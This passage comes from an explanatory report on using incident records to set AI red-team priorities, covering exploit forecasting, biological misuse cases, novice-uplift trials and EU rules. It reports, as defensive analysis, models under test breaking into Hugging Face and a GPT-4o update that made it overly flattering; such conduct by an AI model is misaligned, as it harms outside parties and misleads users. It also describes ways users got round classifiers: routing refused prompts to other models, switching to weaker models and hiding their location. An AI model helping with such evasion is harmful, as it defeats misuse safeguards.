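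Training and testing a model on data from the same sensors makes this harder to notice. If security companies write signatures first for flaws with public attack code, sensors will detect more attacks on those flaws. EPSS will then overestimate how strongly public attack code predicts exploitation, because the code also predicts detection, and a test on data from the same sensors will give the model a higher score for this error.

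Comparing the forecasts with a record that someone else keeps is a useful check. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the EPSS and CVSS scores that new flaws had 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% by each method, and counted how many CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days, excluding flaws already in KEV.

| Flaws published | Selected by each method | Later added to KEV | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Missed by both |
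|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March–December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January–March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

EPSS clearly did better in 2025. So many flaws had a CVSS score of 9.8 that the researchers had to fill most of the CVSS list by breaking ties, and even the best possible tie-break would have caught only 9. In early 2026, CVSS could have caught from 1 to 5 depending on the tie-break, so neither method was clearly better.

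EPSS's coverage was 40% and 27% in these tests, far below the 90.4% that Jacobs and colleagues measured for version 3. The figures are not directly comparable, because Martinuz and Ceravolo used a shorter list, looked only at new flaws and covered a longer period. They also acknowledge that KEV misses attacks. Still, a forecast that scores very well on data from its own sensors can miss most of the exploited flaws that another organisation later records.

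One flaw from the study shows how regularly updating a forecast can help. A week after publication in December 2025, the flaw's EPSS score was 0.035. By day 30 it had risen to 0.638, and CISA added the flaw to KEV in March. Meanwhile, a different assessor's rating had taken precedence, which lowered the flaw's CVSS score from 9.9 to 8.8 and removed it from the CVSS list.

### Estimating past exploitation from old forecasts

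*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) proposes a way to estimate what KEV has missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Mell did the work, published it. Spring works at CISA, which runs KEV.

Their metric, LEV, combines a flaw's old EPSS scores into a probability that somebody has already observed its exploitation. It takes one score for each 30-day period since the first score:

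LEV = 1 − (1 − score₁) × (1 − score₂) × … × (1 − scoreₙ)

Each bracket is the chance of no observed exploitation in that period. A flaw that scores 5% in each of ten periods has a 60% chance of no observed exploitation in any of them, so its LEV is 40%. One real flaw, in a WordPress plug-in, scored no higher than 16% in any of its 20 periods, but its LEV was 70%.

Mell and Spring found several hundred flaws with an LEV of almost 100%, and many of these were missing from the KEV lists they checked. Some may have been outside a list's scope, and others may have attracted only scans and failed attacks. The rest could be what they call visibility errors, in which attackers exploited the flaw without the list's owner knowing. They recommend looking for evidence before adding any of these flaws to KEV.

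Mell and Spring also note that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited, because the model does not use past exploitation as an input. Its developers left this out deliberately. When they tried adding it, the model began to give low scores to any flaw without a recorded attack, since the data did not distinguish "not exploited" from "not observed". A model trained on an AI company's misuse records could easily have the same problem. Mell and Spring propose leaving EPSS unchanged and using the highest of three numbers: the EPSS score, the LEV, or 100% if the flaw is in KEV.

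LEV relies on EPSS, so it cannot reveal a kind of attack that the sensors never detect. Small errors in EPSS also accumulate. If EPSS keeps giving a 1% score to a flaw that nobody will attack, the flaw's LEV will reach about 21% after 24 periods. Mell and Spring say the margin of error is unknown because no public dataset is good enough to test the metric.

LEV is also a poor substitute for KEV. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 10% included no more than 60% of KEV. Attackers will exploit a considerable number of low-probability flaws because there are so many of them, but LEV cannot show which ones.

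### What AI changed in 2026

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that defenders know about. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to KEV, a catalog of flaws known to have been exploited, rose 37%. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws. Microsoft rated 85 of them critical, and attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 by then. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) describes a similar gap in data from the security company VulnCheck.

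This makes ranking more valuable, though the extra work may be smaller than the counts suggest. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that software makers were fixing more flaws in each release without releasing updates more often. The slower growth of KEV is only moderately reassuring, because CISA can add a flaw only after someone detects an attack.

That delay matters more as attackers get faster. Google's exploit_agent case showed that an AI system can turn a patch into a working attack. Meanwhile, CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop said that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix had risen to 43 days.

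In June 2026, CISA stopped setting deadlines for fixing flaws solely by whether they appear in KEV, the most established catalogue of observed attacks. Agencies now also consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them (CISA, 2026). At one large agency, CISA found that only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

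EPSS moved to version 5 the same month. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scored 0.633 on a test of ranking accuracy, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for random guessing. Empirical Security builds the model and sells support for it, and Martinuz and Ceravolo tested only version 4, so an outside comparison would be useful. EPSS is also trained on past attacks, so if AI makes it easy to exploit obscure flaws that attackers used to ignore, the scores could be too low until the model has been trained on enough of the new attacks.

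### What AI red teams would need

AI red teams have no equivalent of a CVE number for most weaknesses in a model's behaviour. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that KEV lists flaws in LiteLLM and other software around models. But if two companies find that their models write malware when a user splits up the request, they have no shared entry to record it under. ATT&CK, which Anthropic used to classify its banned accounts, catalogues what attackers do rather than the model weaknesses that let them do it.

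AI companies also do not appear to combine their detections into one dataset, as EPSS's partners do, though they exchange tips about particular actors. Such a dataset could show when a method that is rare at one company is common at another.

A single company could start scoring its forecasts without waiting for either. Suppose that in January a red team lists 200 combinations of harm and method and picks the 20 it considers most likely to appear in new misuse cases by July. If 15 of the 200 appear and the team picked 9 of them, coverage is 60% (9 of 15) and efficiency is 45% (9 of 20). Picking 20 at random would catch one or two on average. The team should also compare its result with a list copied from the previous period's most common cases. If that list does as well, the team's judgement has added little. Cases that outsiders report would make a better test than the company's own detections,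 for the same reason that KEV is a useful check on EPSS.

The team would have to count attempts as well as successes. If it finds a weakness in February and the company fixes it, attackers may fail in March, and a good prediction will look wasted. EPSS avoids this problem because its sensors record an attempt even when the target is already patched. An AI company can do the same by including refused and blocked requests in the score.

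## Biological misuse, where incident records are thin

Attackers exploit thousands of software flaws a month, so defenders soon find out whether they ranked the flaws well. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check a ranking this way. An attack with an engineered virus could also do far more damage than a typical fraud or break-in, so a red team cannot wait for incidents to learn which tests it needed.

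The public record of AI misuse in biology is also very new. When Anthropic published its September 2026 report, it knew of no other private company that had shared evidence of possible biological weapons work on its platform.

### Five cases, none with proven intent

Anthropic describes five cases, three involving research on dangerous viruses and two involving venoms or toxins. All of this work could serve medicine as well as weapons. The company withholds the technical details and the names of the countries and institutions.

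The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application suggested that civilians were behind the research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic therefore investigated, although the classifier appeared to have blocked every related exchange. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit written outputs from the same research.

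In the second case, the classifiers kept a bird flu researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using its weakest ones. Anthropic thinks these models provided mostly clerical help. In the other three cases, the classifiers largely let the work through. They are designed mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were doing advanced research with plausible medical purposes.

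Some of these users also drew attention by disguising their locations, using randomly generated email addresses or having links to accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. A scientist doing the same work from a supported country, under their own name, would have been much less likely to appear in the report.

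Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether the research in the first case was meant for a weapon. Even the researchers may not know. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

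Anthropic used the findings to update its safeguards and concluded that classifiers cannot be the only protection, because they cannot reliably identify a user's intent. But it introduced strong limits on biology with recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, for a different reason. Tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, and it could no longer say this of its newer models.

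### What zero detections can rule out

Suppose a company monitors *N* relevant conversations, such as all those about virology, and detects no misuse. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are misuse and *d* the detection probability. Each conversation has a chance of *p* × *d* of producing a detection, so the chance of no detections at all is

(1 − *p* × *d*)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*N* × *p* × *d*)

This drops below 5% once *N* × *p* × *d* is greater than about 3. The 95% upper bound on the misuse rate is therefore

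3 ÷ (*N* × *d*)

For one million conversations and a detection probability of 0.1, the bound is 3 in 100,000, so up to 30 cases remain possible. If the detection probability is only 0.01, the number rises to 300.

Monitoring more conversations does not lower the number of cases that could have gone undetected. If the company detected nothing in ten million conversations, the bound on the rate would be ten times lower, but there could still be 30 cases. Only better detection would reduce that number. If there were only one case, the company would have to detect 95% of all cases to be 95% sure of noticing it. That standard would be absurd for most kinds of misuse, but a single case of biological misuse could cause a catastrophe.

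The formula assumes that the company knows its detection probability and that this probability is the same for every case. Suppose red teamers plant equal numbers of crude and careful requests, and the company catches 90% of the crude ones and 2% of the careful ones. The average is 46%, which gives an upper limit of about 7 cases. But if all the real attackers are careful, there could be as many as 150. This is a concern because Anthropic regards openly stated malicious intent as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated.

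The formula also treats conversations as independent, although the bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. If a cover story works in one conversation, it will probably work in the next, so counting people or projects is safer. If the company either catches a user or misses everything they do, a detection probability of 0.1 is consistent with 30 undetected users, who might have had hundreds of conversations between them.

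Finally, the bound covers only conversations that the company monitors. The platform in the first case began using other companies' models for prompts that Claude would refuse, and its developers wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude.

A few detections do not help much. With a detection probability of 0.1, one confirmed case would raise the limit from 30 to about 47. Anthropic's five cases cannot be used in the formula because the company presents them as examples rather than a full count, and nobody knows how many were misuse in the sense that matters.

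### Testing before the first incident

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that anyone who relies on existing evidence will systematically neglect some risks, because companies disclose problems selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented harms leave no evidence until they happen. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. By the reasoning above, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

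Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone regulating what companies may do with their systems. But they think it is a reason to hurry with rules that make companies assess and document risks, because these rules produce the missing evidence. The same argument supports consequence-first testing, which can produce evidence before anyone attempts an attack.

AI companies put this into practice through capability thresholds, such as the critical levels in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The policy Anthropic applied in May 2025 required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

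This is why Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model needed them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the specific worry was that a novice terrorist could use the model to build a far more destructive weapon. Anthropic could relax the protections if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

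OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. A model reaches its threshold for "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway, as a precaution. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends this approach to other developers.

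Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two main reasons for singling out biology. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its first victims. Laboratory materials have also become cheaper and easier to get, so lack of knowledge may now be a larger part of what holds would-be attackers back. Anthropic found that every safety framework published by a frontier AI company by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. It also describes an attack as a low-probability scenario, and its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

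### The objection from common harms

Many critics think policy built on imagined threats is hard to justify, and Casper and colleagues quote several of them. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. The investor Martin Casado wants policymakers to establish what risk AI adds to existing computer systems before they make new rules. A group of seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani says a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before it justifies "highly committal policy".

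They are also discussing regulation, but their argument applies to a test agenda because testing time is limited. Suppose a type of fraud costs its victims $10 million a year, while a biological attack would cost $1 trillion. If the model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack each year, the expected annual cost is $100 million, ten times the cost of the fraud. If the chance is one in a million, the expected cost is $1 million, a tenth of the cost of the fraud. Incident records cannot distinguish between these probabilities, because ten years without an attack would rule out only an annual chance above about 26%.

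A team that always tests for the worst imaginable harm could therefore neglect people who are being harmed now. The dating apps in Anthropic's report reached thousands of people, while the company reports no victims in its five biological cases. Biological tests can also be expensive. One large laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to an account by one of its researchers published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

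Safeguards can also stop scientists from getting answers to legitimate questions. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A classifier that blocked them all would mostly have blocked harmless work, even though the group was chosen because it looked suspicious.

The critics' case is weaker against testing than against restrictions. A test that finds no danger takes time and money, but it can also be a reason to relax a safeguard. That holds only if the test measures help that an attacker could use, and recent evidence on whether tests do this is mixed.

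### Better answers, but not more finished experiments

Models help novices a great deal with written plans. In planning trials that Anthropic reported in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical errors.

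*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had a technical background, and most did a single coding task, either with or without models.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

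The largest laboratory trial had a very different result. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models running without safety classifiers, and the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that represented the main steps in producing a virus.

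Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

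This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more likely to succeed. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The top of the range in this trial is well below fivefold. According to METR, the result surprised most experts, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

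Benchmark scores had looked more alarming. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. OpenAI describes its capability tests as a lower bound, because better prompting or tools might get more out of a model. Even if the tests understate a model's abilities, they can overstate what a novice could do with its help.

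### Why the novices failed

One explanation for the result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working in a laboratory. If that was the obstacle, better models might not help much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was also to blame. They and other researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks.

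They focused on a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as getting it right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded in the laboratory, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Those 29 may have been more capable than the others, so better advice would not necessarily have given everyone a 41% chance. Still, some failures that looked like poor laboratory technique began with a bad plan.

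According to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak write that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works to prevent such misuse, and neither can replace a new trial. But given what they report, it is risky to treat a result from mid-2025 as reassurance about today's models.

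Trials will always lag behind the latest models. AI companies launched four frontier models while this trial was under way. METR recommends a large trial about every six months to check whether cheaper tests are still a good guide, and wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them. This approach works best for models that a company can still control after release, which excludes open-weight ones.

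Red teams also need to replace the cheaper tests regularly. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, while recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. A red team can drop many of the older questions and spend the time on the harder ones.

### What a few cases can still add

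A red team cannot use incident records to estimate how likely a biological attack is, but it can use them to correct its assumptions about who might try. The two largest studies tested novices, and OpenAI's threshold also concerns novices. But Anthropic describes the people in its five cases as working scientists, and several had state support or links to state institutions. A skilled team may need a model for different tasks, such as designing a study or analysing results, and may be much better at noticing the model's mistakes.

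There is less evidence about how much models help such people. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard, harmless laboratory procedure, and the procedure became 79 times as efficient over several rounds of experiments. This suggests that a model can contribute more than textbook knowledge when capable people run the experiments. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and Anthropic's cases are a good reason to develop more tests for that threshold.

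Published cases are not a reason to stop testing novices, because novices' refused requests are unlikely to be notable enough to publish. The company's internal records of blocked requests would be a better guide to how often novices make such requests.

The users in these cases asked for help with grant applications, data analysis and progress reports, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions in the reports vague. A red team that asks only for weapon instructions would not test requests like these. It could instead give a model a long, realistic research project, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous parts, and check whether the safeguards detect when the purpose becomes worrying.

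A red team should run the same test with ordinary research projects. Most of the 35 efforts Anthropic found were civilian science, so they could provide realistic examples of work a safeguard should allow. Without such examples, a team could achieve a high detection rate by blocking nearly every biologist.

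## What the cases share, where they differ, and a way to set the agenda

Biology has too few records of misuse to guide a test agenda. The other seven cases have more, but an analyst who trusted the raw counts in any of them could have gone badly wrong.

| Case | What people recorded | What they missed | Did adversaries react? | Did finds steer the next search? | Did anyone measure the bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
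| Google DeepMind's cyber tests | Attempts by known hacking groups to use Gemini | Criminals and unidentified groups | Yes | Probably, since Google watched groups it already tracked | No |
| Anthropic's banned accounts | Accounts with enough detail to map | Undetected attackers and thinly documented accounts | Yes | Yes, through new classifiers | No |
| Published case reports | Cases that companies found notable | Routine misuse, and anything undetected | Yes | Partly, through shared tips | In part, for security companies only |
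| Wald's bombers | Hits on planes that returned | Hits on planes that did not | Not in Wald's model | No | Yes |
| Airport metal detectors | Terrorist attacks of each type | The shift to other attacks, if analysts counted only hijackings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Police and ranger patrols | Crimes and snares that patrols found | Those in places with few patrols | Partly, since patrols deter some crime | Yes | Yes, with a survey and field tests |
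| Software flaws | Attacks that sensors or investigators noticed | Targeted attacks, and flaws without a CVE number | Yes | Partly, if companies write signatures for known flaws first | In part, by comparing two records |
| Biological misuse | Five cases without proven intent | Unknown | Yes, one operator returned within days | Yes, through updated safeguards | No |

None of the AI developers in these cases appears to have published an estimate of how much misuse it misses. Researchers in the older fields could measure the bias because they had data that did not depend on the search. Wald knew how many bombers had set out, Lum and Isaac had a survey of drug use, and Enders and Sandler had counts of kidnappings as well as hijackings.

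AI companies also face attackers who change their methods, and each investigation affects where the company looks next. Wald could ignore both problems, so his correction, though the most precise of the eight, is hard to copy. Ranger patrols are a closer match, since poachers can move their snares and rangers tend to return to places where they have found them before.

### Rare harms, failed attempts and outside observers

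The number of recorded cases limits what a team can do with them. With 200 cases a year, random variation makes the count uncertain by about 15% either way, so the team can correct the count and rank it against others. With 8 cases, the underlying average could be anywhere from 3.5 to 16. Eight cases are enough to show that the harm is real, but a ranking based on them is unreliable.

Including failed attempts in a record can also change which misuse looks most common. Google's Gemini records and the sensor data behind EPSS include them, while Verizon's breach data cover only attacks that succeeded. Suppose attackers ask a model for malware 100 times and for help with reconnaissance 20 times, and the model refuses 95 of the malware requests and none of the reconnaissance requests. Malware is then five times as common among attempts, but reconnaissance is four times as common among successes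 (20 versus 5).

A red team needs counts of both successful and attempted misuse. The successes point to a weakness in how the model handles reconnaissance. The attempts show that people keep trying to get past the malware refusals, so the team should keep testing those refusals. If it saw only successes, it might drop the malware tests because the refusals were working.

Finally, a record is easier to check when someone else keeps one too. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests. The case shows that a victim can notice an attack before the developer understands its own part in it, although no outside attacker was misusing the models here.

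Companies can also learn from each other's discoveries. Sinha and colleagues describe a method for extracting a model's training data that researchers reported to OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. A red team should therefore add other companies' known weaknesses to its list, even if its own misuse records don't show them.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how they use the agreement. Sharing should help them fix weaknesses sooner, although it makes their records less independent.

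### Dividing 100 days of testing

If the red team at the invented provider described earlier divided its 100 days according to the recorded cases, it would spend 65 on malware and only 3 on automated intrusion.

To improve on this, the team can estimate the total harm from each type of misuse:

estimated harm = recorded cases ÷ recording rate × harm per case

The recording rate is the detection probability multiplied by the chance of usable detail.

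The harm per case is a judgement. In this example, a typical malware case counts as 1, a scam as 0.5 and an automated intrusion as 100, because an intrusion can disrupt a whole organisation. These weights should reflect the harm the model adds. If criminals could do the same thing just as easily without the model, the weight should be low even if the crime is serious.

The team also keeps 20 of its 100 days as an exploration reserve and divides the other 80 by estimated harm:

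| Type of misuse | Recorded cases | Recording rate | Estimated true cases | Harm per case | Estimated harm | Share of harm | Test days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware writing | 200 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 12.5% | 10 |
| Scam text | 100 | 0.025 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 25% | 20 |
| Automated intrusion | 8 | 0.16 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 62.5% | 50 |

Correcting for detection moves scams ahead of malware. The harm weights then put intrusion first, although it is the rarest of the three.

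The table leaves out biological misuse. There are no confirmed cases on record, so the formula would give it zero days however large the harm weight. A company that considers such an attack possible should therefore give tests for biological misuse a separate budget, based on the consequences of an attack and on what the model can do. Otherwise these tests could use up the whole exploration reserve.

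### How to use the exploration reserve

The team could spend 8 of the 20 reserved days on harms that outside specialists suggest, 8 on methods drawn at random from its list of untested methods, and 4 looking through groups of ordinary conversations for uses that nobody has listed. The random draw matters because specialists tend to suggest harms they already know about.

The 20% figure is only an example, as there is no established standard for how large the reserve should be. A company that has never measured its detection rates has reason to set aside more. It can adjust the share later by comparing how many weaknesses each kind of testing finds per day, giving serious ones more weight. If 80 days of targeted testing find 16 weaknesses and 20 days of exploration find 5 that are equally serious, exploration is finding slightly more per day and probably deserves more time.

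One disappointing year is a poor reason to cut the reserve. Even if exploration finds a serious weakness once every 20 days on average, there is a 37% chance of finding none in 20 days. The team should also commit to the reserve before testing begins, because a manager worried about a release date will be tempted to spend those days on familiar problems.

### What happens if the detection estimate is wrong

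Suppose the company's detection probability for automated intrusion is really 0.05 instead of 0.20. The same 8 recorded cases then represent about 200 real ones, and the agenda changes considerably:

| | Detection probability 0.20 | Detection probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated true intrusions | 50 | 200 |
| Intrusion's share of estimated harm | 62.5% | 87% |
| Days for malware writing | 10 | 3 |
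| Days for scam text | 20 | 7 |
| Days for automated intrusion | 50 | 70 |

Collecting more incidents would not reveal this error. If the company assumes a detection probability of 0.20, its 8 recorded intrusions are few enough that intrusion's share of the harm could be from 42% to 77% by chance. Four years of similar records, with 32 intrusions in total, would narrow the range to between 53% and 70%. (Both ranges ignore the smaller random errors in the other two counts.) But if the true detection probability is 0.05, the correct share is 87%, and the extra records would have made the company more confident in a wrong estimate.

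Fifty planted test accounts could probably settle the question. The company would catch about 10 of them if its detection probability were 0.20, but only 2 or 3 if it were 0.05. If it took six or more catches as a sign of the higher figure, it would be right about 95% of the time, as long as the testers behaved like real attackers. In this example, one round of planted tests is more informative than three extra years of incident records.

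Mistakes in the harm weights matter just as much. If an intrusion did 400 times as much harm as a malware case, instead of 100 times, intrusion's share would also be 87%. No simple experiment can settle these weights, but the team can check how much its priorities depend on them. With a detection probability of 0.20, intrusion ranks first as long as its weight is above 40, so experts whose estimates range from 60 to 300 can still agree on the top priority.

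### Weaknesses the company cannot fix

The formula allocates time according to harm, but a test prevents harm only if the company can act on what it finds. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. For example, researchers have for over a decade studied images altered to fool image-recognition models, with little progress in making the models robust.

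Ordinary computing has a few problems like this too, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. The industry blocks known attacks and adds safeguards to make new ones harder. Sinha and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, with several layers of defence around a model that will never be fully secure. Once a red team has shown that this kind of weakness exists, it will often learn more by testing the surrounding layers than by finding another example.

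A team can account for this by estimating the chance that a day of testing will find something the company can fix. Suppose the chance is 30% for malware writing, 20% for automated intrusion and 5% for scam text, which is lower because most requests for scam text look like honest ones. If the team multiplies each harm share by the matching chance and divides the 80 days in proportion to the results, malware gets about 17 days, intrusion 57 and scams 6.

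Scams would still cause a quarter of the estimated harm, so the low figure means that the company should put more of its effort into other defences, such as looking for fraud across many accounts. A team also becomes less likely to find something useful once it has found the easy problems, so the company should recalculate after 20 or 30 days instead of committing all 57 days to intrusion at the start.

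### When to recalculate

The numbers used to set the priorities should have expiry dates, as the priorities do. If a new classifier doubled the detection probability for malware and the company still divided by the old recording rate, malware's share of the harm would seem to rise from 12.5% to 22%, and the team would spend extra days on malware only because detection had improved.

The company should therefore remeasure its detection rate whenever it changes its classifiers. It should also redo the calculation for each new model, which may change the harm per case. For example, an intrusion that once required a skilled operator may need only a single instruction with the new model.

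### What companies say they do

AI companies have published much more about how misuse affects their safeguards than about how it affects their red teams' priorities. Guru and colleagues write that what Anthropic learned from the banned accounts "directly shapes" how it builds Claude. Most of their examples concern detecting and blocking misuse. Anthropic has also created a programme that verifies security professionals, so that they can keep using its models for work that resembles an attack.

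Guru and colleagues' main example of testing is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before releasing it widely, to design safeguards before attackers get access. This is closer to consequence-first testing than to testing that starts from detected misuse. Guru and colleagues do not describe a finding from the banned accounts that changed what Anthropic's red team tested.

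Google DeepMind has given the most detailed account of a link between misuse and testing. Outsiders can judge whether the method of Rodriguez and colleagues makes sense, but they cannot check the choices against the misuse records, which Google has not released. OpenAI has said less about the link. It says its investigations have improved its threat modelling, but readers cannot trace a particular investigation to a particular test.

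In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what AI companies had published about incidents. It found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Such frameworks may have existed internally, and new legal duties have since taken effect. The institute also found no misuse reports from Meta about its most advanced models.

OpenAI told the institute that it had "integrated lessons learned" from incidents into its formal response plans. Its example was a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering, which OpenAI quickly reversed. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Both answers are about what a company does after something goes wrong, and they give little information about how it chooses its next tests.

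An outsider would need to see the agenda as well as the results to check the link between detected misuse and red-team priorities. In cyber red teaming, the organisation and its testers already agree on rules of engagement before a test begins, which set out the scope, the types of attacker and the priorities. An AI company could show an outside evaluator a similar document, with a note of whether each priority came from a misuse case, a capability threshold or the exploration reserve. The evaluator could then pick ten serious misuse cases and see how many led to a test.

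The evaluator's terms of access would matter too. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had responded appropriately to what it knew. An evaluator with a similar restriction could confirm that a misuse case had occurred but not find out whether the company had ignored it.

### European rules on learning from incidents

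The European Union's AI Act has the clearest legal link between incidents and risk assessment. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on these duties. The Code's drafters expected that part to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

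When companies that sign the Code identify a model's risks, they must consider information about serious incidents and near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. They must take incidents into account again when they estimate how likely and severe each harm is. They also agree to investigate the causes of serious incidents "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment".

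If an incident seriously undermines a company's reasons for considering the risks of a model it has already released acceptable, the company has to update its report on the model and carry out a full assessment, although it can reuse the parts that still apply. Incidents and near misses involving similar models also count, so a company may have to act on a competitor's experience.

The link between incidents and testing is looser. Signatories must use background information about each risk when they design their evaluations, but reviewing past incidents is only one of the suggested ways to gather it, and red teaming is only one of the suggested forms of evaluation. A company could therefore comply without changing its red team's agenda after an incident.

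The Code also limits how far a company can rely on its records. Every signatory has to assess four risks, whether or not it has recorded an incident:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. This is similar to an exploration reserve, but the Code does not set a minimum share of testing time for it.

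Most misuse would not count as a serious incident under the Code. The Code gives a company two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyberattack, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A refused request for malware, for example, would normally fall outside these categories.

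Ordinary misuse can still enter the assessment through the monitoring that companies must do after release. The Code suggests collecting information about violations of a model's usage rules, and watching public forums and known malware. Its rules on monitoring and incidents require companies to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but not to estimate how much they miss. The drafters recognised that useful evidence may be lost if a company starts collecting it only after an incident.

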